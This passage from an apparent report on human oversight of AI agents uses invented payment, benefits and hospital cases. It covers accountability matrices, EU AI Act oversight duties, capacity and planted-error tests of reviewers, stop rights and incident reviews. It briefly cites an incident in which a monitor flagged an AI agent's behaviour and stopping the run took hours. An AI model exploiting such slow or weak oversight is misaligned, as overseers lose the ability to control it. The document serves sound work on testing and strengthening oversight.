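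Crootof and colleagues distinguish several jobs that a human might do: correct errors, take over in an emergency, justify decisions, treat the people affected with dignity, slow the process down or take responsibility. These jobs need different people and different working conditions. The payments supervisor is bad at correcting errors in 21 seconds and does little to slow the agent down, but can easily be blamed. If a law doesn't specify the job, an organization can comply by choosing the cheapest one. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to decide which job the human should do and then regulate the whole system of people and machines.

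The criticism applies more strongly to Article 22 than to the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act has a stated aim, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 22 could be meant to catch mistakes or to let people put their case to another person, and a reviewer chosen for one purpose might be poor at the other.

The AI Act has a different weakness, according to Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier's 2025 article on automation bias in the Act. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of the bias. But the bias also depends on the system's design and the setting where people use it, and the provider controls only part of that. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the benefits office using the system decides how many cases each person reviews. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that a duty to enable awareness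 is hard to enforce, and question whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead. They recommend that technical standards for the Act draw on current research into how people work with AI.

Their doubts about awareness fit the survey of developers who use coding agents, in which those who knew of the dangers didn't review more closely. Awareness may still help some people, but it doesn't give anyone more time.

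AI agents raise a further difficulty because much thinking about human oversight assumes separate decisions at which a person can step in. Baum and colleagues think their anticipatory oversight is arguably consistent with Article 14. If they are right, a deployer could assign oversight of an agent to the person who sets its limits, who would be the treasurer at the invented company. Those limits alone probably wouldn't be enough, though, because Article 14 requires effective oversight while the system is running.

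### The case for naming someone

Regulators have good reasons to insist on a named person. Naming someone helps with the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. It also gives people who want a decision reconsidered someone to contact. An executive who could lose a career has a reason to ask awkward questions, even if the organization may treat a fine as a business expense.

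After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, senior managers at British banks have had written statements of what they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager only if they show that the manager failed to take steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.

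In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer of the bank TSB in 2018, when its move to a new computer system went badly wrong and locked customers out of their accounts. The regulator faulted his oversight of the supplier that carried out the move, not his failure to spot a particular bug.

This is a better model for an A than a signature on every payment. The person named can change budgets, suppliers and timetables. Taking reasonable steps protects that person from a penalty, though perhaps not from having to explain what happened. Under a similar rule, an investigator looking into the forged invoice would start by asking the treasurer why one person was approving 1,200 payments a day.

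## How can an organization test whether its matrix is true?

The invented company can test the A (accountable) entries in its matrix before anything goes wrong. Its treasurer can ask why one person approves 1,200 payments a day before an investigator has to. The company should test the entries one at a time, because the supervisor's A for approving payments could be false even if the same person's A for training new staff is true.

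Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two kinds of test in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a paper about the EU's AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist to check, for example, whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has had adequate training. Researchers can also study overseers at work and measure whether they notice bad outputs and override them. The checklist is cheap, but an arrangement that catches nothing could pass it. Although the study directly measures how well oversight works, it takes money and expertise, and its results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest using the study when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

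They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organization can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible. So the company should write down what counts as a pass before the test starts. The treasurer shouldn't run the test. Under a 2004 auditing standard published by the SEC, the American securities regulator, auditors should not rely on tests by the people who operate a control, because those people aren't objective enough.

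### Weak evidence

A signature alone proves little, so the same standard, since replaced, suggests that the auditor redo the check, ask the signer how many errors they have found, and ask managers about errors the signer missed. The current PCAOB standard ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents and redoing the work. A log of approvals is a document, so it is weaker evidence than redoing the work. AWS recommends recording each reviewer's identity and the time of each decision, and says that such a record satisfies compliance requirements. Even if it does, it doesn't show whether the reviewer looked at the work before deciding.

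Approval rates are no better. The agent makes about 24 errors a day, so a supervisor who caught 80% of them with no false alarms would refuse 19 payments. A supervisor who refused 19 payments at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about one error every three days. A record with no refusals at all is more informative, as Ghanem (2026) notes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security. But *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

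A training certificate shows that somebody completed a course. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases known to be wrong. If the organization records how many of those cases the trainee finds, it has some evidence of the trainee's skill.

### A measure for each part of the test

The table gives a measure for each of the six conditions that a true A must meet, and a way someone could spoil that measure.

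| Condition | What to measure | How someone could spoil the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Payments this person has stopped, and how many of them a manager later released | Refusing a few harmless payments for show |
| Practical ability | Whether a refusal stops the money in an unannounced drill | Warning people about the drill |
| Time | Minutes needed for proper checks against minutes available | Declaring that a proper check takes 20 seconds |
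| Information | Share of sampled payments for which the person can open every source document | Adding links that nobody has time to follow |
| Competence | Errors found without the AI's help | Practicing on the test cases |
| Freedom from penalty | What happened to people who refused | Punishing them in ways that leave no record |

### The capacity test

Time is the cheapest condition to test, so the company should start there:

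checks possible = minutes available ÷ minutes per check

In seven hours, the supervisor can make 105 four-minute checks, but there are 1,200 payments. The supervisor's A therefore fails the test, however skilled and conscientious the supervisor is, and the company didn't need an experiment to find this out.

Even 105 is optimistic. If 2% of payments are wrong and each refusal takes another 15 minutes to sort out, the average check takes 4.3 minutes and the supervisor can make only 97. The supervisor also can't concentrate for seven hours without a break. The EU lets airport staff inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. That limit may not suit an office, because invoices are different from X-rays and, according to the same work, little is known about how screeners'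 performance changes over time. But if the supervisor could check payments for only half the day, the original 105 would fall to 52.

A daily total can also hide a rush. A supervisor with 100 payments to review a day would pass the basic test, but if 60 of them arrived at 3 p.m. for a 5 p.m. bank deadline, the supervisor would have time to review only 30. Ghanem therefore compares the typical review time with the time available for the decision and tracks how many items are waiting.

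The easiest way to cheat on the test is to shorten the four minutes allowed for each check. At 20 seconds per check, the supervisor could check 1,260 payments, and the A would pass the test. The company should time competent people whose checks catch an acceptable share of known errors, and use their average time. It shouldn't use the times in the payment system's log, because the supervisor may leave a payment open while answering the phone.

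### Testing the other conditions

To test authority, the company can look for the last payment the supervisor stopped and confirm with the bank that the money didn't leave. If a manager later released it without a good reason, the supervisor's veto is weaker than the matrix suggests. The company also needs a drill, because the "reject" button may have stopped working since that refusal. It could set up a small payment to an account it owns, have the supervisor refuse it without warning the technology team, and see whether the money moves. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists a similar check, which is to confirm that a human operator can take control at any time.

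The treasurer, who answers for the agent as a whole, needs a different drill. Ghanem argues that such a person must be able to stop the process but doesn't have to approve individual actions, and recommends timing how long a stop takes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes an incident at OpenAI. A monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. At the invented company, a delay of two and a half hours would let through about 430 payments.

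To test whether a supervisor has the necessary information, an auditor can sit at the supervisor's screen, use the supervisor's login and try to open the invoice, purchase order, delivery record and bank details for 50 past payments. The agent's summary doesn't count as a source. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing their outputs alone. The benefits caseworker, who sees only a summary, would fail this test.

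To test competence, the company can give the supervisor a set of invoices without the agent's summaries, allow four minutes for each and count the errors they find. It can then compare the result with their performance at the normal pace of 21 seconds. If they catch 80% of the errors with four minutes and 30% at the normal pace, the pace is the problem. If they catch 30% both times, more time won't help much. Ghanem recommends repeating the unaided test periodically, because people who only supervise a machine lose practice. He also suggests reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, which would show how often they disagree with it.

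Freedom from penalty is the hardest condition to measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a useful standard, which is that overriding the AI should not harm a person's career, even if the organization measures how much work people get through. An auditor could list everyone who refused an output in the past year and compare their later pay, performance reviews and shifts with those of colleagues who didn't. In a small team this comparison would show little, so the auditor should also talk confidentially to reviewers, including some who have left. If nobody refused anything, they may have been afraid to. At the invented company, the treasurer has already told the supervisor to keep up or leave, so the A fails this condition too.

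### Planting errors

Reviewers could have all six things and still miss most errors. The most direct test is to plant errors in their normal work and count how many they catch.

Suppose the company plants three wrong payments a day for 20 working days. About 24 real errors already reach the supervisor each day, so three more shouldn't change how often they expect one. The supervisor catches 18 of the 60 planted errors, or 30%. Chance would change the result somewhat if the company repeated the test, so it should also report a 95% confidence interval, which a standard method puts at roughly 20% to 43%. If the supervisor catches the agent's own errors at a rate within that range, between 14 and 19 of them get through each day.

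| Planted errors | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 60 | 18 | 30% | 20% to 43% |
| 240 | 72 | 30% | 25% to 36% |

Ten planted errors are too few to be of much use, but sixty are enough to show that the supervisor misses more than half. To be reasonably confident that the supervisor's true catch rate is above 80%, the company would need the supervisor to catch 55 of the 60.

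The company should also report each kind of error separately, because the total can hide a weakness. The supervisor might have caught 15 of 20 wrong amounts but only 3 of 40 forged bank details. The company should count false alarms as well, because a supervisor who refused every payment would catch all 60 errors.

The company also has to decide where to plant the errors. A forged invoice sent to the agent tests the agent and the supervisor together. To test the supervisor alone, the company has to change the payment record after the agent finishes with it. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies measure how many planted flaws get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. Outside testers have already planted failures to test some of the monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

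### Precedents from airports

Other industries have done this for years. According to Pistillo and colleagues, American regulators require medical laboratories to process samples whose results are known but kept from them. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a fake gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more fake threats also caught more real items, so the software measures something useful. But screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items. A planted-error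 test may similarly overstate how well the payments supervisor catches real errors.

### Making the test realistic, secret, safe and fair

Planted errors are often too easy to spot. In the test of AI peer review, Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the AI systems found them right away. A payments test could avoid this by copying errors that the agent has made.

Reviewers may also learn to recognize the test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one fake threat in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. But the effect on detection was small. They estimated that screeners would have missed 12.8% of the fake threats, instead of 11.7%, without the badly aligned images.

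The company can check whether its planted errors are realistic by having someone carefully recheck a random sample of the agent's real payments. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on errors planted independently. If the result is well above one, the reviewer misses more of the real errors than the planted ones suggest. Rechecking 1,000 payments would take about 67 hours and turn up roughly 20 errors. If the supervisor had caught four of those, the miss rate would be 80%, compared with 70% for the planted errors, and the ratio would be about 1.1. Twenty errors are too few to tell whether that difference is real. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends also tracking defects found after review, including their severity and how long they took to find.

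The supervisor should know that tests happen, but not when or on which payments. The airport's screeners knew that the software monitored them. Telling people about the tests is fairer than testing them secretly, but it may make them more careful than usual. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that people can't predict them. Somebody independent should also keep a sealed list of the planted payments. Otherwise, an employee who had forged a real invoice could claim that it was part of the test.

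No planted error should be able to cause harm. At the airport, a screener who spotted a fake threat learned at once that it was fake, then had to inspect the image again without it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that also tells screeners when they have missed a fake threat. For payments, a program separate from the agent should block every item on the sealed list after the supervisor approves it and before it reaches the bank. In case the block fails, the false bank details should belong to an account the company owns. Afterwards, somebody must restore the correct details so that the real supplier gets paid. Planting a tenfold overdose among the hospital pharmacist's real prescriptions would be too dangerous, so the hospital should use invented patients in a separate system, even though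 the pharmacist will know it is a test.

The results could also create a moral crumple zone. A manager who sees that the supervisor missed 70% of the planted errors may conclude that the supervisor is careless, even though the test measured what a person can do in 21 seconds. The test report should therefore show the workload next to the score and go to whoever sets the volume of work.

Sixty errors are also too few to rank individuals. A supervisor who caught 24 of them might be no better than one who caught 18. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the tests weren't too easy. They recommend a more reliable score, which took 214 tests on average, when results have consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

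### What would a pass mean?

Suppose a supervisor who checks 100 payments a day meets all six conditions and catches 55 of 60 planted errors. The company then has good evidence that this person could catch those kinds of errors during those weeks.

Planting errors to test the matrix gives an organization no evidence about errors that nobody thought to plant. The test also might not reveal problems that appear only across many decisions, like the pattern of rejected students in Baum and colleagues' example. Some work also has no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once, so a company can't simply plant an unfair decision and count who objects.

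A passing result also goes out of date. The payment system already records the number of payments, so the company could repeat the capacity test automatically every day. Planted-error tests take more work, but the company should repeat them after a major update, because a new model may make different mistakes, and when a new supervisor starts.

A pass also does not show that nearly all outgoing payments are correct. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb for testing claims that a kind of work needs no review: the number of items to audit is three divided by the highest acceptable error rate, and the audit must find no errors. The same arithmetic applies to payments that the supervisor has approved. To show that fewer than one in a thousand is wrong, the company would have to recheck about 3,000 of them and find no errors.

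After a real loss, a pass would be evidence against a supervisor's claim that nobody could have done the job. But it wouldn't show that the supervisor was careless with the payment in question, because a supervisor who catches 55 of 60 planted errors is doing the job well and still misses one in twelve.

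## How should the matrix and the work change when the test fails?

The invented company's supervisor can properly check 105 payments a day, but the matrix makes the supervisor accountable (A) for 1,200. The company can give the supervisor the missing time, power or information, move the A to someone who already has them, or stop using the AI for that task. Moving the A costs the least, so companies will probably try it most often, but it can make the matrix accurate without stopping any wrong payments.

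### Choosing a repair

The supervisor mainly lacks time. With about eleven more supervisors, the company could spend four minutes checking each payment. If each supervisor caught 80% of errors, about five a day would get through instead of 17.

Fixing one condition can make another fail. The benefits caseworker has 30 minutes for each of 14 refusals a day but sees only the AI's summary. Suppose the office gives the caseworker the full files, and each takes an hour to read. The caseworker then has the information but has time for only seven of the 14 refusals. The office therefore has to repeat the whole test after each fix.

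If the company moves the A instead, it needs someone with the authority to accept the risk that remains. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) calls such a person or role a "Responsibility Anchor". In its account, an agent can do the work but can't accept the risk, and a person who works with agents can accept it only with formal authority. Nobody gave the supervisor authority to decide how many wrong payments the company could tolerate. The treasurer, who is also the company's finance director, has that authority and in effect used it by choosing the volume.

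Moving the A is reasonable for supplier payments because the company bears most of the losses. It would be a poor fix at the benefits office, where the head could truthfully be named as accountable for refusals that nobody had read, but the claimants would still go without the money. The office should give the caseworker the files and enough time to read them, or stop using the AI to draft refusals.

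Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for introducing AI into a public body. Lines of human accountability must stay clear and just, the staff who work with the system must be able to verify that it functions correctly, and the system must not weaken the body's legitimacy or its care for the long-term public good. The caseworker can't verify anything from a summary, so the office fails the second condition.

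Companies sometimes decide where to use AI by adding up points. Koch and Wellbrock rate a process from 1 to 5 on nine factors, including how easily people can verify the results, and treat a total of 38 or more as a strong candidate for a pilot. A process with the best marks on eight factors and the worst on verifiability would score 41, making it a strong candidate. If it also carried the highest risk, it would score 37, which they still consider suitable with more governance and a trial run. They advise companies not to start with autonomous high-value payments, but somebody who relied on the score alone could miss that. A company should make verifiability a requirement, whatever the total score.

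### The repaired chart

The company's old chart, from when clerks prepared the payments, has two rows.

| Task | Clerks | Supervisor | Purchasing | Treasurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the supplier payment | R | A | C | |
| Check and approve the payment | C | A/R | | I |

Under the new arrangement, the supervisor reviews all 60 payments above $5,000 and 45 of the other 1,140, which a program picks at random. The supervisor answers only for those 105. The treasurer answers for the 1,095 that nobody reviews, and a manager in the technology team, the system owner, answers for the agent's settings and permissions. (Purchasing keeps its C, which the new chart leaves out to save space.)

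| Task | Agent | Supervisor | Treasurer | System owner | Vendor | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the agent, the volume and the tolerated error rate | | C | A/R | C | | |
| Configure settings and permissions | | C | I | A/R | C | Agent does not verify bank details |
| Limit what the agent may release | | C | A | R | | Forgers may learn the $5,000 cutoff |
| Update the underlying model | | | I | I | R | No A: vendor can change the model without notice. System owner to renegotiate by March 1 |
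| Prepare 1,200 payments | R | | I | A | | About 2% contain an error |
| Review 105 payments | | A/R | I | I | | About one error in five gets through |
| Release the other 1,095 | R | | A | I | | About 22 errors a day |
| Stop the agent | | R | I | A/R | | Nobody on duty at night |

The row for updating the model has no A, which breaks Smith and Erwin's rule that every row needs one. Entering the system owner would satisfy the rule, but the owner can't refuse an update. The vendor controls updates, but the current contract doesn't require it to give the company an explanation. Leaving the cell blank, with a date and a name next to it, is better than a false entry, as long as somebody eventually fills it. Until then, the system owner can repeat the planted-error test after each update.

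The new chart also weakens segregation of duties, because the treasurer controls the bank account and now authorizes most of the payments from it. The company should prevent the treasurer from editing payments or influencing the sample. The accountant who reconciles the books could run the sampling program and report the results to the board.

Reviewing 105 payments fills the supervisor's whole day. To leave time for sorting out the errors found, the company would have to cut the random sample to about 38 or find the supervisor some help.

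The random payments are mainly for measuring the agent's error rate. Over 20 days the sample covers 900 payments, which should contain about 18 errors if the error rate is 2%. A supervisor who catches 80% of errors would find only about 14, so the treasurer has to divide the number found by 0.8 to estimate the total. Even if the supervisor found all 18, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 1.3% to 3.1%. The sample would probably be enough to detect a doubling of the error rate within a month, but it could easily miss a rise to 2.5%.

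The next table compares the new arrangement with a quick look at every payment, assuming the 60 large payments average $20,000, the others average $500, and errors are equally common in both groups.

| | Glance at all 1,200 | Check 105 properly |
|---|---|---|
| Errors passed a day | 16.8 | 22.3 |
| Total value of the payments containing them | $24,800 | $15,800 |

More errors get through than before, but they affect less money. The $30,000 forged invoice would now get a four-minute check. A forger who learned about the cutoff could send invoices for $4,900 instead, and each would have about a 4% chance of being in the sample. If the forger sent ten, the supervisor would have a one-in-three chance of reviewing at least one. A program that holds every payment to a newly changed bank account would protect against this better than a larger sample would.

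### One row for each kind of control

Other published charts also divide control over AI among several roles. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) has separate rows for setting an agent's limits, putting a policy into production, reviewing the agent's powers and triggering an emergency stop. Koch and Wellbrock make security accountable (A) for permissions and management accountable for expanding an agent's use. If the invented company's matrix had included a row for expanding use, someone in management would have been accountable for the increase from 100 payments a day to 1,200.

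In Longo's matrix for drone swarms, the engineers who design the operator's screen are responsible for showing uncertainty accurately. The matrix at the caseworker's office has no row for whoever designed the summary, although that design determined what the caseworker could learn from it.

Separate rows don't guarantee that the right person has the A. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, the business owner is only consulted about the agent's limits, and a software role holds both R and A for detecting agents that are stuck waiting for each other. Software can do the detecting, but a person should be accountable if it fails.

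A chart can also leave out the people affected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes replacing a matrix of twelve activities and seven roles with one that assigned seven control functions to four institutional layers. The new matrix showed that the external layer was not accountable for or consulted on anything, although every record was ultimately meant for it. The invented company's suppliers are in the same position. They need to know whom to contact about a wrong payment, though they don't need a letter in every row.

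### Stopping work without a penalty

The new chart lets the supervisor stop the agent, but the supervisor can hardly use that right until the treasurer withdraws the threat to "keep up or leave."

The law offers limited help. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists the provisions for stopping AI in 40 legal instruments, along with who holds each power and what it applies to. It includes the overseer's power to stop a system under the EU's AI Act, but lists none for Utah's 2024 AI law. It doesn't cover what happens afterwards to the person who stops a system.

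So the company will probably have to write its own protection. Workplaces with physical hazards often let any worker halt a job that looks unsafe, and a similar rule could work for payments. Anyone who sees a reason for concern could stop the agent without asking first. A mistaken stop made in good faith wouldn't affect their pay, appraisal or shifts, and managers would lower the day's target to allow for the lost time. The system owner would be accountable (A) for keeping the stop button working but couldn't veto a stop. Koch and Wellbrock would add a right to see what the agent did and a right to training before the employer raises its productivity targets.

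A false alarm that stopped the agent for an hour would delay about 170 payments. The company could delay fewer by letting people hold payments to one supplier without stopping the rest. Somebody might also abuse the rule to slow down work they dislike. But if the treasurer decides who acted in good faith, people who stop the agent will again face the threat of a penalty, so someone the treasurer doesn't manage should decide.

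### Where an incident review should start

After a wrong payment, reviewers should examine the working conditions of the supervisor who approved it before they examine what the supervisor did. They should find out how many payments were waiting, how long the supervisor had for each, what the screen showed, and what happened to the last person who refused one.

Longo recommends designing logs for learning as well as assigning blame, and wants reviews to distinguish a lack of competence from a culpable violation or a reasonable mistake. Reviews should also follow Baum and colleagues in separating bad rules from a system's failure to follow good ones.

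Reviewing the conditions first doesn't excuse everyone. The hospital pharmacist who approved an overdose while on the phone to a friend had plenty of time and full records, so the review would make that mistake look worse.

### What overseers need from their work

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant on a university statistics course for three months. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with students, far too many for the tutors to review in real time. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved.

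The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they worked. But the work was repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. For most of the term the comments made none, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them change the assistant. The researchers used the comments once, to revise the assistant's instructions.

In the ninth week the researchers added several features to the tutors' screen. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. Afterwards, all but one felt more competent at the task, but they still doubted whether their comments mattered. With only eight tutors and about three weeks of use, the study can't show how well these features would work elsewhere.

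It did reveal that the tutors contradicted each other about how the assistant should behave, which no screen could fix. They asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that somebody has to set the standard and take responsibility for it, or the decision falls to whoever happens to be reviewing. At the invented company, the treasurer should decide whether an invoice that is $2 off its purchase order counts as an error, so that the supervisor doesn't end up setting company policy while reviewing payments.

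The filter wouldn't suit the company's random sample. If the supervisor picked the 45 most interesting payments, the results would no longer show how often the agent goes wrong. The supervisor could still choose the order in which to review the randomly sampled payments.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which twelve people with grading experience oversaw an AI's grading of 82 answers. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by regrading everything, which they later judged inefficient. Some felt so responsible for errors that they would have finished the work in their free time. When the participants designed their own screens, two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer.

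The supervisor's new screen should likewise show only the 105 payments to review. If the screen still had an "approve" button for the other 1,095, a conscientious supervisor might try to look at them all, and an investigator might later treat the clicks as approvals. The button would also resemble the "pseudo-choices" that Faas and colleagues warned about after their drone experiment.

### Objections to a truthful matrix

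Spreading A's over several roles may dilute accountability. The new chart gives A's to three roles, but no row has more than one, and each A covers a different decision. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* puts two A's on one row because a policy needs two signatures before it takes effect. Splitting that row in two would show what each signature is for.

The objection is stronger when a failure crosses several rows. Suppose a forged $4,900 invoice matches a real purchase order and isn't in the sample. The treasurer could blame the settings, and the system owner could blame the limit. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) addresses violations that several AI agents in finance produce together and for which perhaps no individual is answerable. It proposes tracing each collective outcome to a named human role. The company could do this by adding a row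 for total losses from wrong payments and giving the treasurer the A. This would largely answer the objection, though arguments about the individual rows would continue.

**Candid records may end up in court.** A written record of gaps can prove that a company knew about a danger and carried on. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, uses the number of incidents that the company had disclosed to investors. A chart that predicts 22 errors a day could also be awkward evidence, although the payment log would contain most of the same facts. A company would look worse if it had told its auditors that a supervisor checked everything. The objection to candid records is still valid, especially when outsiders suffer the harm and a gap stays open for months. Closing gaps quickly reduces the risk, but some companies will still prefer to write nothing down.

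Senior people may refuse the A, which would be useful to know. If the treasurer won't answer for 1,095 unchecked payments, nobody at the company is willing to accept the risk, and the company shouldn't release them unchecked. But the treasurer has more power than the supervisor and could restore the old chart.

Someone above the treasurer therefore has to insist. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* holds the board and senior management accountable for how much risk the firm accepts and for being competent to oversee it, much as British banking rules assign duties to senior managers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that a governance council that can recommend but not decide is only a committee. The objection still holds where neither the board nor a regulator is willing to insist.

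Properly checking all 1,200 payments may cost more than the agent saves, but the checks would take just as long if clerks had prepared the payments. With full review, the company would still keep what the agent saves on preparation and would lose only what it saved when it stopped checking payments properly.

Full review may still be a bad use of money. Suppose eleven more supervisors cost $3,300 a day. On the earlier assumptions, they would reduce the value of payments released with errors by about $8,800 a day. Hiring them would be worthwhile only if the company would otherwise lose more than about 38% of that amount, which is unlikely if most errors are wrong dates or small discrepancies. The treasurer should have to make and defend this calculation.

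Some uses of AI will fail the test. Koch and Wellbrock warn about "botsitting", the hidden time employees spend correcting agents, and recommend measuring it. If an agent saves money only when nobody checks its work, and nobody with the authority will accept the resulting errors, the company should stop using it for that task.

### Has anyone evaluated such a matrix?

No published study appears to have tested whether a matrix redrawn this way reduces errors or makes blame fairer. Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that their framework still needs validation, for example through case studies.

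The closest thing to an evaluation is *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which presents a process for outside experts to assess an AI system. One of the process's four parts is a responsibility matrix that lists six groups, from leaders to the people affected, against the stages of a system's life. The assessors use the matrix to decide which stages to ask each person about.

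The researchers tried the process on a document-tagging tool that a large company had already abandoned and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed eleven people who had worked on or used the tools, and six outside experts. The interviews uncovered real problems. For example, a designer of the tagging tool said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". The interviews also showed that a matrix can be hard to fill in, because several people had more than one role and the teams had changed over time.

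Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They didn't collect data on how the tools performed, and they tested the whole process rather than the matrix alone. In their view, properly assessing effectiveness would require a randomized study that followed organizations over time. An earlier review they cite found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

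A company with many offices could run a small trial by giving the new chart to half of them, chosen at random. Within a few months it could compare the two groups on how many planted errors got through and how often people stopped the agent. Finding out whether the new chart made blame fairer would take much longer, because losses big enough for anyone to investigate are rare.
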